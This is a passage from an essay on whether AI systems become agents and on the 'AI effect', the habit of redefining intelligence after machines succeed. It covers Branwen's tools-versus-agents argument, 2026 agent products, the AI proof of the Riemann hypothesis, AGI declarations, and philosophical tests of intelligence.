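People who work with a program can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", in which players use chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, players left most of the play to the programs and chose between the moves the programs suggested. According to Branwen, by about 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Branwen adds that people mostly want results,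 such as arriving somewhere, rather than advice, such as directions.

Chai and Railton give the similar example of a driverless taxi, which would be useless if the passenger had to specify every action on the way. The taxi also couldn't stop to consult anyone before avoiding an accident. The passenger has to give it a destination and let it work out the rest.

Branwen's other reason is that agents will be more intelligent, because they can choose which data to learn from, how long to think about a question and which experiment to run next. Branwen also offers a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can always restrict itself to answering questions, so it can match the tool where acting doesn't help and beat it where acting does. Branwen acknowledges that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. The proof also compares the best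 possible systems, so a company with a limited budget may still get a better forecaster by training a system only to forecast.

Branwen's definition of agency includes very slight forms of it, such as attention, which lets a neural network concentrate its computation on the most relevant parts of its input. Language models rely on attention, but so does AlphaFold, which few people call an agent. If choosing what to compute is enough for agency, then agency helps with almost every intellectual task, but only because the definition is so broad.

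The computer scientist Boaz Barak accepts that people will build useful agents, but thinks most of the intelligence will come from large models trained to predict fixed data. Coding agents partly support this view, because much of what they know comes from predicting text. They also support Branwen's economic argument, because developers went on to turn the models into agents.

*Tools want to become agents* suggests that a tool might even recommend being made into an agent. If someone asks it for the best plan to achieve a goal, it should consider all of that person's resources, including itself, and the best plan may well be to put the tool in charge. The tool could give this advice without wanting anything, and the person would still decide whether to make it an agent.

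### Agents on sale in 2026

Three large AI companies launched personal agents within about six weeks in autumn 2026. Meta released Muse on 8 September, OpenAI announced Dots later that month, and Anthropic offered an early version of Claude Duet on 21 October (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide*). Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects.

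OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* says that Dots "find ways to help before you ask". A Dot might notice that a television its user bought recently is now $300 cheaper, check whether the shop refunds the difference, and start a claim once the user approves. The model that only answers failed Wooldridge and Jennings's test for weak agency because it takes no initiative. A Dot that works as OpenAI describes would pass, even though it needs permission to start the claim.

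Cost slowed the spread of Dots. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they were at first available only with a $100 monthly subscription, partly because they use so much computing power. OpenAI opened them to $20 subscribers on 2 December, after making its models more efficient. Dots are a feature of ChatGPT, which people can still use just to ask questions, so these agents have not yet replaced the tools.

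OpenAI has also measured how often its agents complete research tasks at the company without human help. It published the results in November in *Research acceleration* (2026). The table gives the estimates from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Time the task would take a person | Completed unaided in March | Completed unaided in October |
|---|---|---|
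| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI sells agents and estimated these figures itself, but not all of them are flattering. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that its agents still failed to finish most of these tasks alone and quotes the company as saying that "humans are still central to AI development". In September, Fortune (2026) quoted OpenAI as saying that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

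These launches and figures are good evidence that builders turn capable models into agents once the agents work well enough, as Branwen predicted when few such products existed. They are much weaker evidence that intelligence produces goals by itself. OpenAI designed Dots to take the initiative, and its researchers gave the coding agents their tasks. The doubling in seven months doesn't distinguish between the two explanations either, because better programming, greater persistence, or both may let an agent finish more tasks.

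A more informative experiment would compare two models that do equally well on written problems, one trained only to answer questions and the other trained on long tasks. Researchers could give both the same harness and assignment, and keep introducing new obstacles. If both models kept finding ways around them, that would suggest that persistence comes with intelligence. If only the model trained on long tasks did, the persistence would come from that training, and builders could choose to leave it out.

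## Abilities once called intelligent and later called computation

People started asking machines to take the initiative only fairly recently. Before that, they asked for long division, then chess, then conversation, and machines eventually managed all three. According to the AI effect, each ability stopped counting as intelligence once a machine had managed it. Showing this takes more than a list of machines' successes. It requires evidence that someone called the ability intelligent beforehand and that someone withdrew the description afterwards.

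### Arithmetic

In the eighteenth century, calculating well was a sign of a good mind. In *Enlightenment Calculations* (1994), the historian Lorraine Daston describes how calculation lost that standing, a change that began with clerks rather than machines.

In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony had to produce enormous new tables of logarithms for the revolutionary government. He borrowed the division of labour from Adam Smith's description of a pin factory. A handful of mathematicians chose the formulas, a second small group worked out starting values and instructions, and sixty to eighty others filled in the tables using only addition and subtraction.

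| Number | Square | Increase from the previous square | Change in that increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | | |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | |
| 3 | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 7 | 2 |
| 5 | 25 | 9 | 2 |

To find the square of 6, a clerk adds 2 to 9 to get 11, then adds 11 to 25 to get 36. The clerk never multiplies and need not know that the numbers are squares. Logarithms don't follow such a simple pattern, but a formula of this kind approximates them accurately enough over a short range.

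The English mathematician Charles Babbage reported in 1832 that nine-tenths of the third group knew no arithmetic beyond addition and subtraction, and that they were usually more accurate than colleagues who knew more. Work that needed so little understanding looked suitable for a machine. Babbage spent years trying to build the Difference Engine, a machine meant to produce tables by the same repeated additions.

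Arithmetic had lost much of its prestige before machines did much calculating, but it kept some, since psychologists still put it in intelligence tests.

### Chess

In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first AI programs, said that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that programs might one day beat anyone at chess, but that they would be generally intelligent and as temperamental as people. Asked for a game, such a program might reply that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

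Deep Blue had neither. It examined about 200 million positions a second and beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in May 1997. Hofstadter had already changed his mind in February 1996, when an earlier version won a single game against Kasparov. "I used to think chess required thought," he told the New York Times, adding that he now realised it didn't. He still considered Kasparov a deep thinker, but said a machine could play chess without deep thinking, much as an aeroplane can fly without flapping its wings.

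Others reacted similarly. Chess had been a stand-in for thinking, but after the match it "suddenly became less important in the intelligence discussion", according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. Hofstadter himself provided the clearest example of a pattern he described. The article credits him with arguing that people redraw the borders of "real intelligence" whenever machines reach them, to keep humans distinct.

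### Reading print and taking dictation

Hofstadter wrote in the 1980s that the central problem of AI was the question "What is the letter 'a'?" He meant recognising the letter in any style, including new ones. Machines could already read ordinary print, but this did little to make people consider them intelligent. In *Where's the AI?* (1991), the AI researcher Roger Schank wrote that people had once regarded character readers and chess programs as AI, but that most no longer did because the programs worked. If he was right, chess programs had begun to lose their status as AI several years before Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov.

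In 1969 John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Labs, argued that a typewriter that took down whatever people said would probably need intelligence and knowledge of language comparable to a native speaker's. Listeners don't hear every sound clearly, and they fill in the gaps by guessing what the speaker is likely to mean. The dictation programs that went on sale in the 1990s used a much cruder method, calculating which words were most probable given the sounds and the previous few words. They had nothing like a native speaker's knowledge and made plenty of mistakes, but they were useful.

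The evidence about what people said after computers acquired these abilities mostly concerns the label "AI". The philosopher Nick Bostrom told CNN in 2006 that once AI becomes useful and common enough, people stop calling it AI. That is a weaker claim than saying people stop thinking the ability requires intelligence. A shop may sell "dictation software" because customers know what dictation is, without anyone having decided that taking dictation requires no intelligence.

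### Where the sayings come from

The most famous saying about the AI effect has two versions, one about what belongs to AI as a research field and the other about the concept of intelligence. Hofstadter printed the first in 1979 as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet" and called it Tesler's theorem, after the computer scientist Larry Tesler. Tesler later wrote on his website that this was a misquotation, and that in about 1970 he had actually said "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". Hofstadter's version fits dictation software quite well. Tesler aimed his at people who define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, and who therefore conclude that anything a machine or an animal can do is not intelligence.

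In *Machines Who Think*, a history of AI first published in 1979, Pamela McCorduck wrote that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, "there was a chorus of critics to say, 'that's not thinking'". She also noticed that other fields absorbed the programs that worked, which left AI researchers with only the unsolved problems.

The third saying comes from Rodney Brooks, who was running MIT's AI laboratory when he told Wired magazine in 2002 that each time researchers figure out a piece of intelligence, it stops being magical, and "we say, 'Oh, that's just a computation.'" Brooks's "we" includes the researchers themselves, whereas McCorduck was describing their critics. Brooks also thought an ability loses its status when people understand how it works, while for Tesler it was enough that a machine had it. Deep Blue, whose builders could explain its method,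 met both conditions. A neural network can meet only Tesler's, because it can master a task without anyone knowing quite how.

### Go

In July 1997, within three months of Kasparov's defeat at chess, George Johnson wrote in the New York Times that a computer's victory over a human Go champion would be a sign that AI was becoming as good as the real thing. Go is harder for computers than chess because players have far more possible moves each turn, and it is much harder to write rules for judging who is ahead. The astrophysicist Piet Hut told Johnson that such a victory might take a hundred years or longer.

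In March 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, four games to one. It judged positions with neural networks trained on human games and on games against itself. Its 37th move in the second game astonished the commentators. AlphaGo had calculated that a human would play that move about one time in ten thousand.

Reactions to AlphaGo were divided. In *Why AlphaGo Is Not AI*, published in IEEE Spectrum within days of AlphaGo's win, the roboticist Jean-Christophe Baillie argued that real AI has to make sense of the world by interacting with it through a body, which is close to the learning claim. Lee Sedol had thought of AlphaGo as a mere machine calculating probabilities, but he called it creative after seeing move 37. He had more reason than most people to belittle the achievement, since he had just lost the match.

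### Conversation

Conversation is the oldest criterion. Descartes wrote in 1637 that a machine might utter words, but could never arrange them into a sensible answer to whatever was said to it, as even the dullest person can. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed his test to replace the question of whether machines can think.

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists then both at the University of California San Diego, ran the three-party version of the test on modern language models in 2025. In an earlier, easier version, judges talked to one partner each and took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time. In the three-party version, the judge chats with a person and a machine at the same time, then decides which is the person. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes the design. Nearly 500 people took part, some undergraduates and others recruited online. The conversations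 lasted five minutes, or fifteen in a replication. Some models received a "persona" prompt, which told them to adopt a particular character and writing style.

| System | Share of judges who picked it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with a persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without a persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without a persona | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
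| GPT-4o | 21% |

When GPT-4.5 was given a persona, judges took it for the human nearly three times out of four, well above the half expected from guessing. Turing's forecast was less demanding. He expected that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes, so a machine would need to fool judges only 30% of the time. GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1 met that standard even without a persona.

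Bergen said the result "forces us to rethink what it measures". He thinks the test increasingly measures humanlikeness, since the models won by making the kinds of mistakes people make, not by showing what they knew. The scores in the table support this, because the persona doubled GPT-4.5's score without making it any better at reasoning, and GPT-4o did no better than a program from the 1960s that could do almost nothing else. Bergen withdrew a famous criterion just after a machine had met it, but he did not say that the models lack intelligence. He said that AI can already answer many questions faster and more accurately than people, so "raw brainpower" is no longer the issue.

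Scientific American notes that GPT-4.5's success "barely made the news", though in its view a machine that could talk fluently about science would have alarmed people in the 1990s.

### Mathematics in 2026

Under the Riemann hypothesis, the prime numbers are spread out about as evenly as they would be by chance. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) gives a version for beginners, in which each number x behaves roughly as if it had a probability of 1/ln(x) of being prime. Adding up these probabilities for the numbers up to a million predicts about 78,630 primes, roughly 130 more than the actual 78,498. If the hypothesis is true, the error never grows much faster than the square root of the last number counted, which is 1,000 for a million.

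On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean than humans have written in total. Independent mathematicians ran the proof through several checking programs and confirmed it the next day. According to Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, they also confirmed that the code states the real hypothesis and does not alter a definition or exploit a loophole in the software.

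Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that, for three decades, people had named this problem more often than any other as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Yudkowsky was writing after the proof, when correct predictions are easier to remember. He also reported that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected one in about 2035, which at least shows that they thought the problem was difficult.

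The mathematician Yates later saw the proof as the moment when people realised that AI had overtaken them "in arguably the most difficult of human mental endeavours", and compared it to AlphaGo's move 37. Two months earlier, 25 Fields medallists had conceded, in a declaration published in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), that language models could now solve major outstanding problems in many fields. They objected to companies using those problems as benchmarks, which they consider harmful to mathematics.

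The main complaint about the Riemann proof is that nobody understands it. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Alpöge released no readable paper alongside the code. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he first said such a paper would run to over 250,000 pages, then admitted he was joking and that the true figure was 60,000. He also guessed that most of it was unnecessary. Aaronson expects mathematicians to be satisfied only when they can reconstruct the ideas themselves, which will probably take years.

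Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede turned this complaint into an argument in September, after OpenAI had announced an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, reason roughly as follows:

1. Solving a mathematical problem requires a proof that is logically correct and that mathematicians can understand and use.
2. OpenAI's proof is certified as correct, but it is not clear that it gives mathematicians any understanding.
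3. So OpenAI has produced an answer, which is not yet a solution.

In November they made a similar case about Alpöge's proof.

De Toffoli and Duede have good evidence that the condition in the first premise predates AI proofs. The mathematician William Thurston argued in 1994 that mathematicians want understanding from proofs, and the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for each of these problems, says that a proof gives "not only certitude, but also understanding". Philosophers and mathematicians had similar worries in the 1970s about a proof of the four-colour theorem that relied on a computer to check a very large number of cases. But De Toffoli and Duede also say that correctness and understanding used to coincide, because nobody could write an enormous correct proof without grasping the ideas behind it, so mathematicians rarely had to decide which mattered more.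 De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, suggest that the flood of AI proofs may now lead mathematicians to "articulate a new ideal".

The argument is about what mathematics has gained, not whether Claude is intelligent. If a team of mathematicians spent 2027 extracting a beautiful idea from the 17 million lines, the problem would then have a solution by De Toffoli and Duede's standard, but what Claude did in November 2026 would be the same.

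None of these mathematicians says that finding the proof was just a computation. Olle Häggström's colleague came closest, denying that AI is creative because it has never posed a question as important as Riemann's. So far, then, mathematics is a poor example of the AI effect. The Clay Institute may have to settle part of the matter formally, since it has not decided whether Alpöge should receive the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules date from "a pre-AI era" (Forshaw, 2026, *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*).

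### Whether anyone changed their criterion

The AI effect sounds like an accusation of inconsistency, which is only fair if the same people stated the criterion and then abandoned it.

| Ability | Who treated it as a sign of intelligence | Who denied this after machines had it | Same person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Newell, Shaw and Simon; Hofstadter | Hofstadter | Yes, in Hofstadter's case |
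| Reading print | People in general, according to Schank | Most people, according to Schank | Unclear |
| Go | Johnson | Baillie | No |
| Conversation | Descartes and Turing | Bergen, in part | No |
| Mathematics | Various people, according to Yudkowsky | None of the mathematicians quoted above | No |

Chess is the only case in which a named person, Hofstadter, changed his mind, and he changed it less than it seems. *Gödel, Escher, Bach* lists abilities that he considered essential for intelligence, such as responding flexibly to situations, making sense of ambiguous messages and coming up with new ideas. Chess isn't on the list. Hofstadter had believed that playing the best chess would require abilities like these, and when Deep Blue showed that it didn't, he gave up that belief but didn't need to change his list.

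Other critics had rejected a test long before any machine passed it. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stored a sensible reply for every possible stage of a conversation of limited length. It would pass the Turing test by looking up its answers, but Block thought it would have the intelligence of a toaster. A year earlier, John Searle had argued that a program could converse perfectly in Chinese without understanding a word. Both objections were more than forty years old when GPT-4.5 passed the test. Even if they are wrong, Block and Searle did not raise them in response to its success. Richard Sutton's demand that intelligent systems have goals also came earlier, since by his own account it was behind his work in 2003.

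Ada Lovelace made an even older objection in 1843, when she wrote that a more ambitious machine designed by Babbage had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". She named no particular task, so a machine could not meet her criterion simply by winning a game. Häggström's colleague made much the same demand in 2026. But a criterion like this is stable partly because it is vague, since people can disagree about whether move 37 originated anything.

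Some early critics and enthusiasts did name specific tasks, and machines have still done only some of them. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted in 1970 that machines would be able to grease a car, read Shakespeare and tell jokes, and would get into fights and office politics. In 1997, someone using this list could say that Deep Blue didn't fulfill Minsky's prediction without changing the criteria. A language model can discuss Shakespeare and tell jokes, but it would need a body to grease a car.

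The criterion for AGI later became easier for machines to meet. Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that common definitions of AGI stopped including physical tasks when machines kept struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. This change reverses the AI effect, in which people stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence because machines can do it.

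### Companies that declare the line crossed

The term AGI became popular partly because of Deep Blue. The physicist Mark Gubrud introduced it in 1997, and it spread in the early 2000s among researchers who thought their colleagues were spending too much effort on single tasks such as games, and who were open about wanting more than chess. Mitchell describes the term as an attempt to return to the field's original goal of broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, heard it as "a pejorative" for everybody else's research.

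In its charter, OpenAI describes AGI as "highly autonomous" systems that do better than people at most of the work that has economic value. The word "autonomous" makes agency part of the definition, so a system that answered every question better than any human but never did anything on its own would not count. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, criticises the economic criterion. She says it leaves out such things as care and ethical judgement, and that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, laws and institutions. The same software could therefore qualify as AGI after a change in the labour market.

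Microsoft invested a billion dollars in OpenAI in 2019, and the two companies' agreement came to depend partly on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. They revised it on 28 October 2025. Microsoft would keep its special access to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI declared AGI, and an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft also gained rights to "post-AGI" models until 2032. Scientific American could find no agreed way for the panel to decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI.

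Less than a year later, on 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing for reporters with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." According to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, Brockman said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, takes this to mean that AGI had become a marketing term that OpenAI could now use without consequences.

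Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently said nearly the same thing on a podcast, calling AGI "a very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term", Information Age reports. If the term is irrelevant, the announcement that the company has reached AGI may itself be marketing. The term's vagueness doesn't make Brockman wrong, but the charter's definition is precise enough to count against him. In October, a month after the briefing, OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half of its two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, according to the company's own figures. That is impressive, but well short of the charter's standard of outperforming humans at most valuable work.

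Outside OpenAI, Nvidia's Jensen Huang agreed with Brockman. The ARC Prize Foundation, whose puzzles Brockman had cited, declined to call Astra AGI. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser got different answers from three researchers who had been thinking about general intelligence long before the term became fashionable. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term, had been using Astra and found that it did nothing he couldn't do himself, though it worked faster. He also thought it lacked a creative spark. Its inability to do more than he could is a strange reason not to call it generally intelligent, since a machine that could do everything a skilled researcher does would have reached human level by most definitions. The lack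 of a creative spark is a real objection, similar to Lovelace's.

Joscha Bach objected that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet. It would be more compact than a person, would have read far less and would learn better. This is similar to Chollet's view that intelligence is efficiency at learning, except that Bach sets the bar above human level, so a person with ordinary learning ability would not meet it.

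Blaise Agüera y Arcas thinks that AGI had already arrived. He separates how general a system is from how good it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were barely articulate but could attempt almost anything that people put into words. In his view, predicting text well requires so much knowledge of the world that mastering language leads to other abilities. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he says. He had argued this in a 2023 essay with Peter Norvig, so by his criterion AGI arrived at least three years before Brockman's announcement.

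## Why the criteria move, and when the move is justified

Douglas Hofstadter stopped believing that chess requires thought after a machine won one game against the world champion. He may have changed his mind out of wounded pride, or he may have responded reasonably to learning something new about chess. Psychologists have looked for evidence of that kind of pride, and philosophers have debated what there was to learn about chess.

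### Protecting what makes people special

Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, social psychologists then both at Stanford, became interested in the subject when AlphaGo was beating the best Go players. People discussing the news kept bringing up what AI still couldn't do. According to social identity theory, people define themselves partly by contrast with groups they don't belong to. Santoro and Monin suspected that AI had become such a group, and that people would respond to its progress by changing their idea of what makes someone human.

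The researchers tested this in five studies with 5,111 people. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes how they listed 20 human attributes and asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were of each. People saw only a small gap between humans and AI for ten "shared" attributes, such as using logic, using language and sensing temperatures, but a large one for ten "distinctive" attributes, such as having a sense of humour, being moral, feeling love and having desires.

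In the main experiment, about 800 people read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable features of trees. They then rated how essential each attribute is to being human. Those who read about AI gave the distinctive attributes higher ratings than those who read about trees. In a later study, simply telling people that AI was improving had the same effect.

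Santoro and Monin called this the AI effect, but that isn't what the term usually means. They had also expected people to downgrade the shared attributes, but people who read about AI still considered logic and language just as essential. Participants were also rating what is essential to being human, and someone can think love is essential to being human without thinking that it takes intelligence. Simmons doesn't say how large the shift was, which matters because an experiment with 800 people can detect quite a small one.

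In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin list desires among the attributes that people rated as more essential to being human after reading about AI. The same reaction may partly explain why people now insist that an intelligent machine must want things.

They collected their data in the months before ChatGPT made language models familiar, and later experiments on related questions have had mixed results. Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024), in *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind*, found that after exposure to language models, people thought more highly of their own minds but considered the attributes of a mind less unique to humans. This doesn't contradict Santoro and Monin, because an attribute can be essential to humans without being unique to them, as having a heart is. But people determined to keep humans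 distinct would be unlikely to start seeing those attributes as less unique to humans.

PsyPost reported in 2025 on experiments in which people who saw an emotional, dancing robot came to see other people as less human. When the researchers said the robot also had superhuman abilities such as X-ray vision, the effect reversed. People may therefore emphasise their humanity mainly when a machine is obviously unlike them. If so, they might feel little need to do so with a chatbot that makes human mistakes.

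### When someone explains the trick

Alan Turing suggested a different cause in a 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. He wrote that how far we regard something as intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. If we can explain and predict its behaviour, "we have little temptation to imagine intelligence".

Turing's example was a "paper machine", a person who plays chess by following written rules with pencil and paper, as a computer would. A judge plays against both the paper machine and an ordinary opponent. Turing had tried something like this and thought the judge might find it hard to tell them apart. The person who wrote the rules could watch the same game and see only someone following them.

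Turing described the AI effect in a 1952 BBC discussion, nearly two decades before Larry Tesler's saying about it. He spoke of people who learn how a machine does something, decide that its method is "really rather base", and refuse to call it thinking.

Explaining how something performs a task should not, by itself, count against its intelligence. Otherwise, a full explanation of the brain would prove that nobody had ever been intelligent. Whether an explanation counts against intelligence should depend on what it reveals. We think less of a mind reader when we learn that he has an accomplice in the audience, but not of someone when we learn that she multiplies 98 by 7 by subtracting 14 from 700.

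Loss of mystery also fits chess programs better than language models, which many people call mere computation although nobody can fully explain their answers. People can explain how developers train these models. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (Roitblat, 2025) lists 17 things that people contribute to them, from the training data to the prompt, and one that the machine contributes, which is adjusting its own connection strengths to reduce its errors. That describes the training, but it doesn't show how the finished model solves a problem, just as a list of what teachers and textbooks supplied wouldn't show how a pupil does algebra.

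### Success by another route

Roitblat has a better argument about tests. In the early 1900s, the Paris schools asked the psychologist Alfred Binet to identify pupils who would need help. Binet could not measure intelligence directly, so he and Theodore Simon looked for proxies, easily scored things that tend to accompany it. A proxy works only for some test-takers. An English vocabulary test reveals little about the intelligence of a child who grew up speaking Spanish, and Roitblat thinks it reveals nothing about that of a machine whose designers chose its vocabulary.

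Chess was also a proxy for intelligence. People who play it very well rely on memory, planning and judgement, which are useful for many other tasks, so it was reasonable to treat skill at chess as a sign of intelligence. Programmers then found that a machine could win by searching through a vast number of possible moves, a method with very few other uses.

Roitblat says that inferring a machine's method from its success is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Whales live in the sea, but it doesn't follow that anything living in the sea is a whale. The inference is logically invalid, but a success can still be evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the machine was to succeed without intelligence.

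Suppose someone thinks a new chess program has a 10% chance of being generally intelligent and, if it is, a 50% chance of beating the world champion. The program wins. The table shows what they should conclude, depending on how likely they thought a program without general intelligence was to win.

| What they believe about programs without general intelligence | Chance that such a program wins | Chance that the winner is generally intelligent |
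|---|---|---|
| They almost never win | 0.5% | 92% |
| Fast search is often enough to win | 50% | 10% |

The first result is (0.1 × 0.5) ÷ (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.005), and the second replaces 0.005 with 0.5. In the second row, they end at the same 10% they started with, so they have learned nothing about the program's intelligence from the win. They still mean the same thing by general intelligence and have only learned that there is another way to win, which is roughly what happened to Hofstadter.

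People make the same correction about animals. In Quanta Magazine, Melanie Mitchell draws a warning from Clever Hans, a horse in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst discovered that Hans was responding to tiny movements that questioners made unknowingly, and that the horse usually failed when the questioner didn't know the answer. Concluding that Hans couldn't do arithmetic didn't require a higher standard for arithmetic.

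### A machine that looks up its replies

Ned Block's lookup machine supports a similar point about conversation. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block imagines programmers who list every conversation two people could type in an hour and keep the ones in which the second person's replies are sensible. To give the replies a consistent personality, they might choose what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

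The machine works like this:

1. The judge types a sentence.
2. The machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types its second sentence.
3. The judge replies.
4. The machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and types its fourth sentence, and so on.

Block's machine has a sensible reply to whatever the judge says, but if it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the internal processes that produce it.

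Block argues that this does not give "intelligent" a new meaning. In his example, a man called Jones plays two grandmasters at once, black against one and white against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. He cannot lose both games, and a spectator might think him a genius. Anyone who found out what he was doing would change their mind, without feeling that they had changed the meaning of a word.

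The obvious difficulty with the machine is its size. Block supposes there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words, and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them. That makes (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Turing and the mathematician Max Newman had already considered a machine like this in the 1952 discussion. According to IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, they said its search might take "thousands of millions of years".

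Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible. If intelligence is just the capacity to converse sensibly, then anything with that capacity must be intelligent, including imaginary things. This is a good argument against the definition but a much weaker one about real machines, because a real machine that can talk sensibly about almost anything can't be doing it by looking up whole conversations. It might still rely on simpler tricks. Block points out that people in long conversations get bored, ramble and misread what the other person wrote, so a machine with some stored replies and a few tricks might do as well as most people.

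### Whether any performance could count

If a perfect conversation doesn't show intelligence, perhaps nothing a machine does could. A critic could always attribute the machine's cleverness to its programmers.

Block rejects this. He claims only that one kind of process, repeating what somebody else thought of, is not intelligent. If people built a machine with general ways of learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, as a child's is even if the parents worked hard to produce it. A machine also wouldn't have to think as we do to be intelligent. If friendly Martians turned out to have a very different psychology from ours, Block says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to call them unintelligent.

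Block admits he can't say exactly what the lookup machine lacks, beyond a certain "richness" in how it processes information. He doesn't need to say more to refute the definition. If someone's definition of life implied that paper clips are alive, we could reject it without having a theory of life. But anyone who uses Block's argument against a particular machine has to show that the machine works like the lookup machine.

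Roitblat takes the stricter view that we cannot infer how a problem was solved from the fact that it was solved. Taken literally, this would apply to people too, since nobody can watch another person's reasoning. According to IEEE Spectrum, Turing's basic message was that we should not set the bar higher for computers than for people, and we don't examine our friends' brains before deciding that they think.

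Roitblat can fairly reply that we already know other people have human brains, so we need less evidence about them. That justifies asking for more evidence from machines, but not an unlimited amount. Success on varied tasks is much stronger evidence than success on similar ones. If an unintelligent shortcut has a 50% chance of working on any one task, and a system succeeds at ten tasks so different that each would need its own shortcut, the chance that shortcuts would work on all ten is about one in a thousand. Real tests are rarely that independent, since a model that memorised one set of exam answers may have memorised others.

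### Words that are precise enough from a distance

Other revisions happen because the original criterion was too vague to apply. In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared this to driving from New York to the Bay Area. For most of the journey, the driver doesn't need a more exact destination. Near the end, it matters whether they are going to San Francisco or San Jose, two cities in the region about fifty miles apart. If the passengers then argue about which one they are going to, that doesn't mean anyone has moved the destination.

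In 1950, no machine could hold a conversation, learn a new job or prove an important theorem, so nobody had to say which of these abilities mattered most for being "as intelligent as a person". Machines have since acquired some of these abilities well before others, so people now have to say which matter most.

A vague definition of intelligence can also give people an excuse to change the criteria. If someone says they always meant a different criterion just as a system meets the one they stated, they may be telling the truth, but it is reasonable to wonder whether they are.

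### Three tests for a fair revision

These explanations suggest three ways to check whether someone has revised a criterion fairly:

1. They stated the new criterion before machines met the old one.
2. They apply it equally to humans, so that a person who did the same thing in the same way would get the same verdict.
3. It predicts something else that the machine will fail to do, and other people can check.

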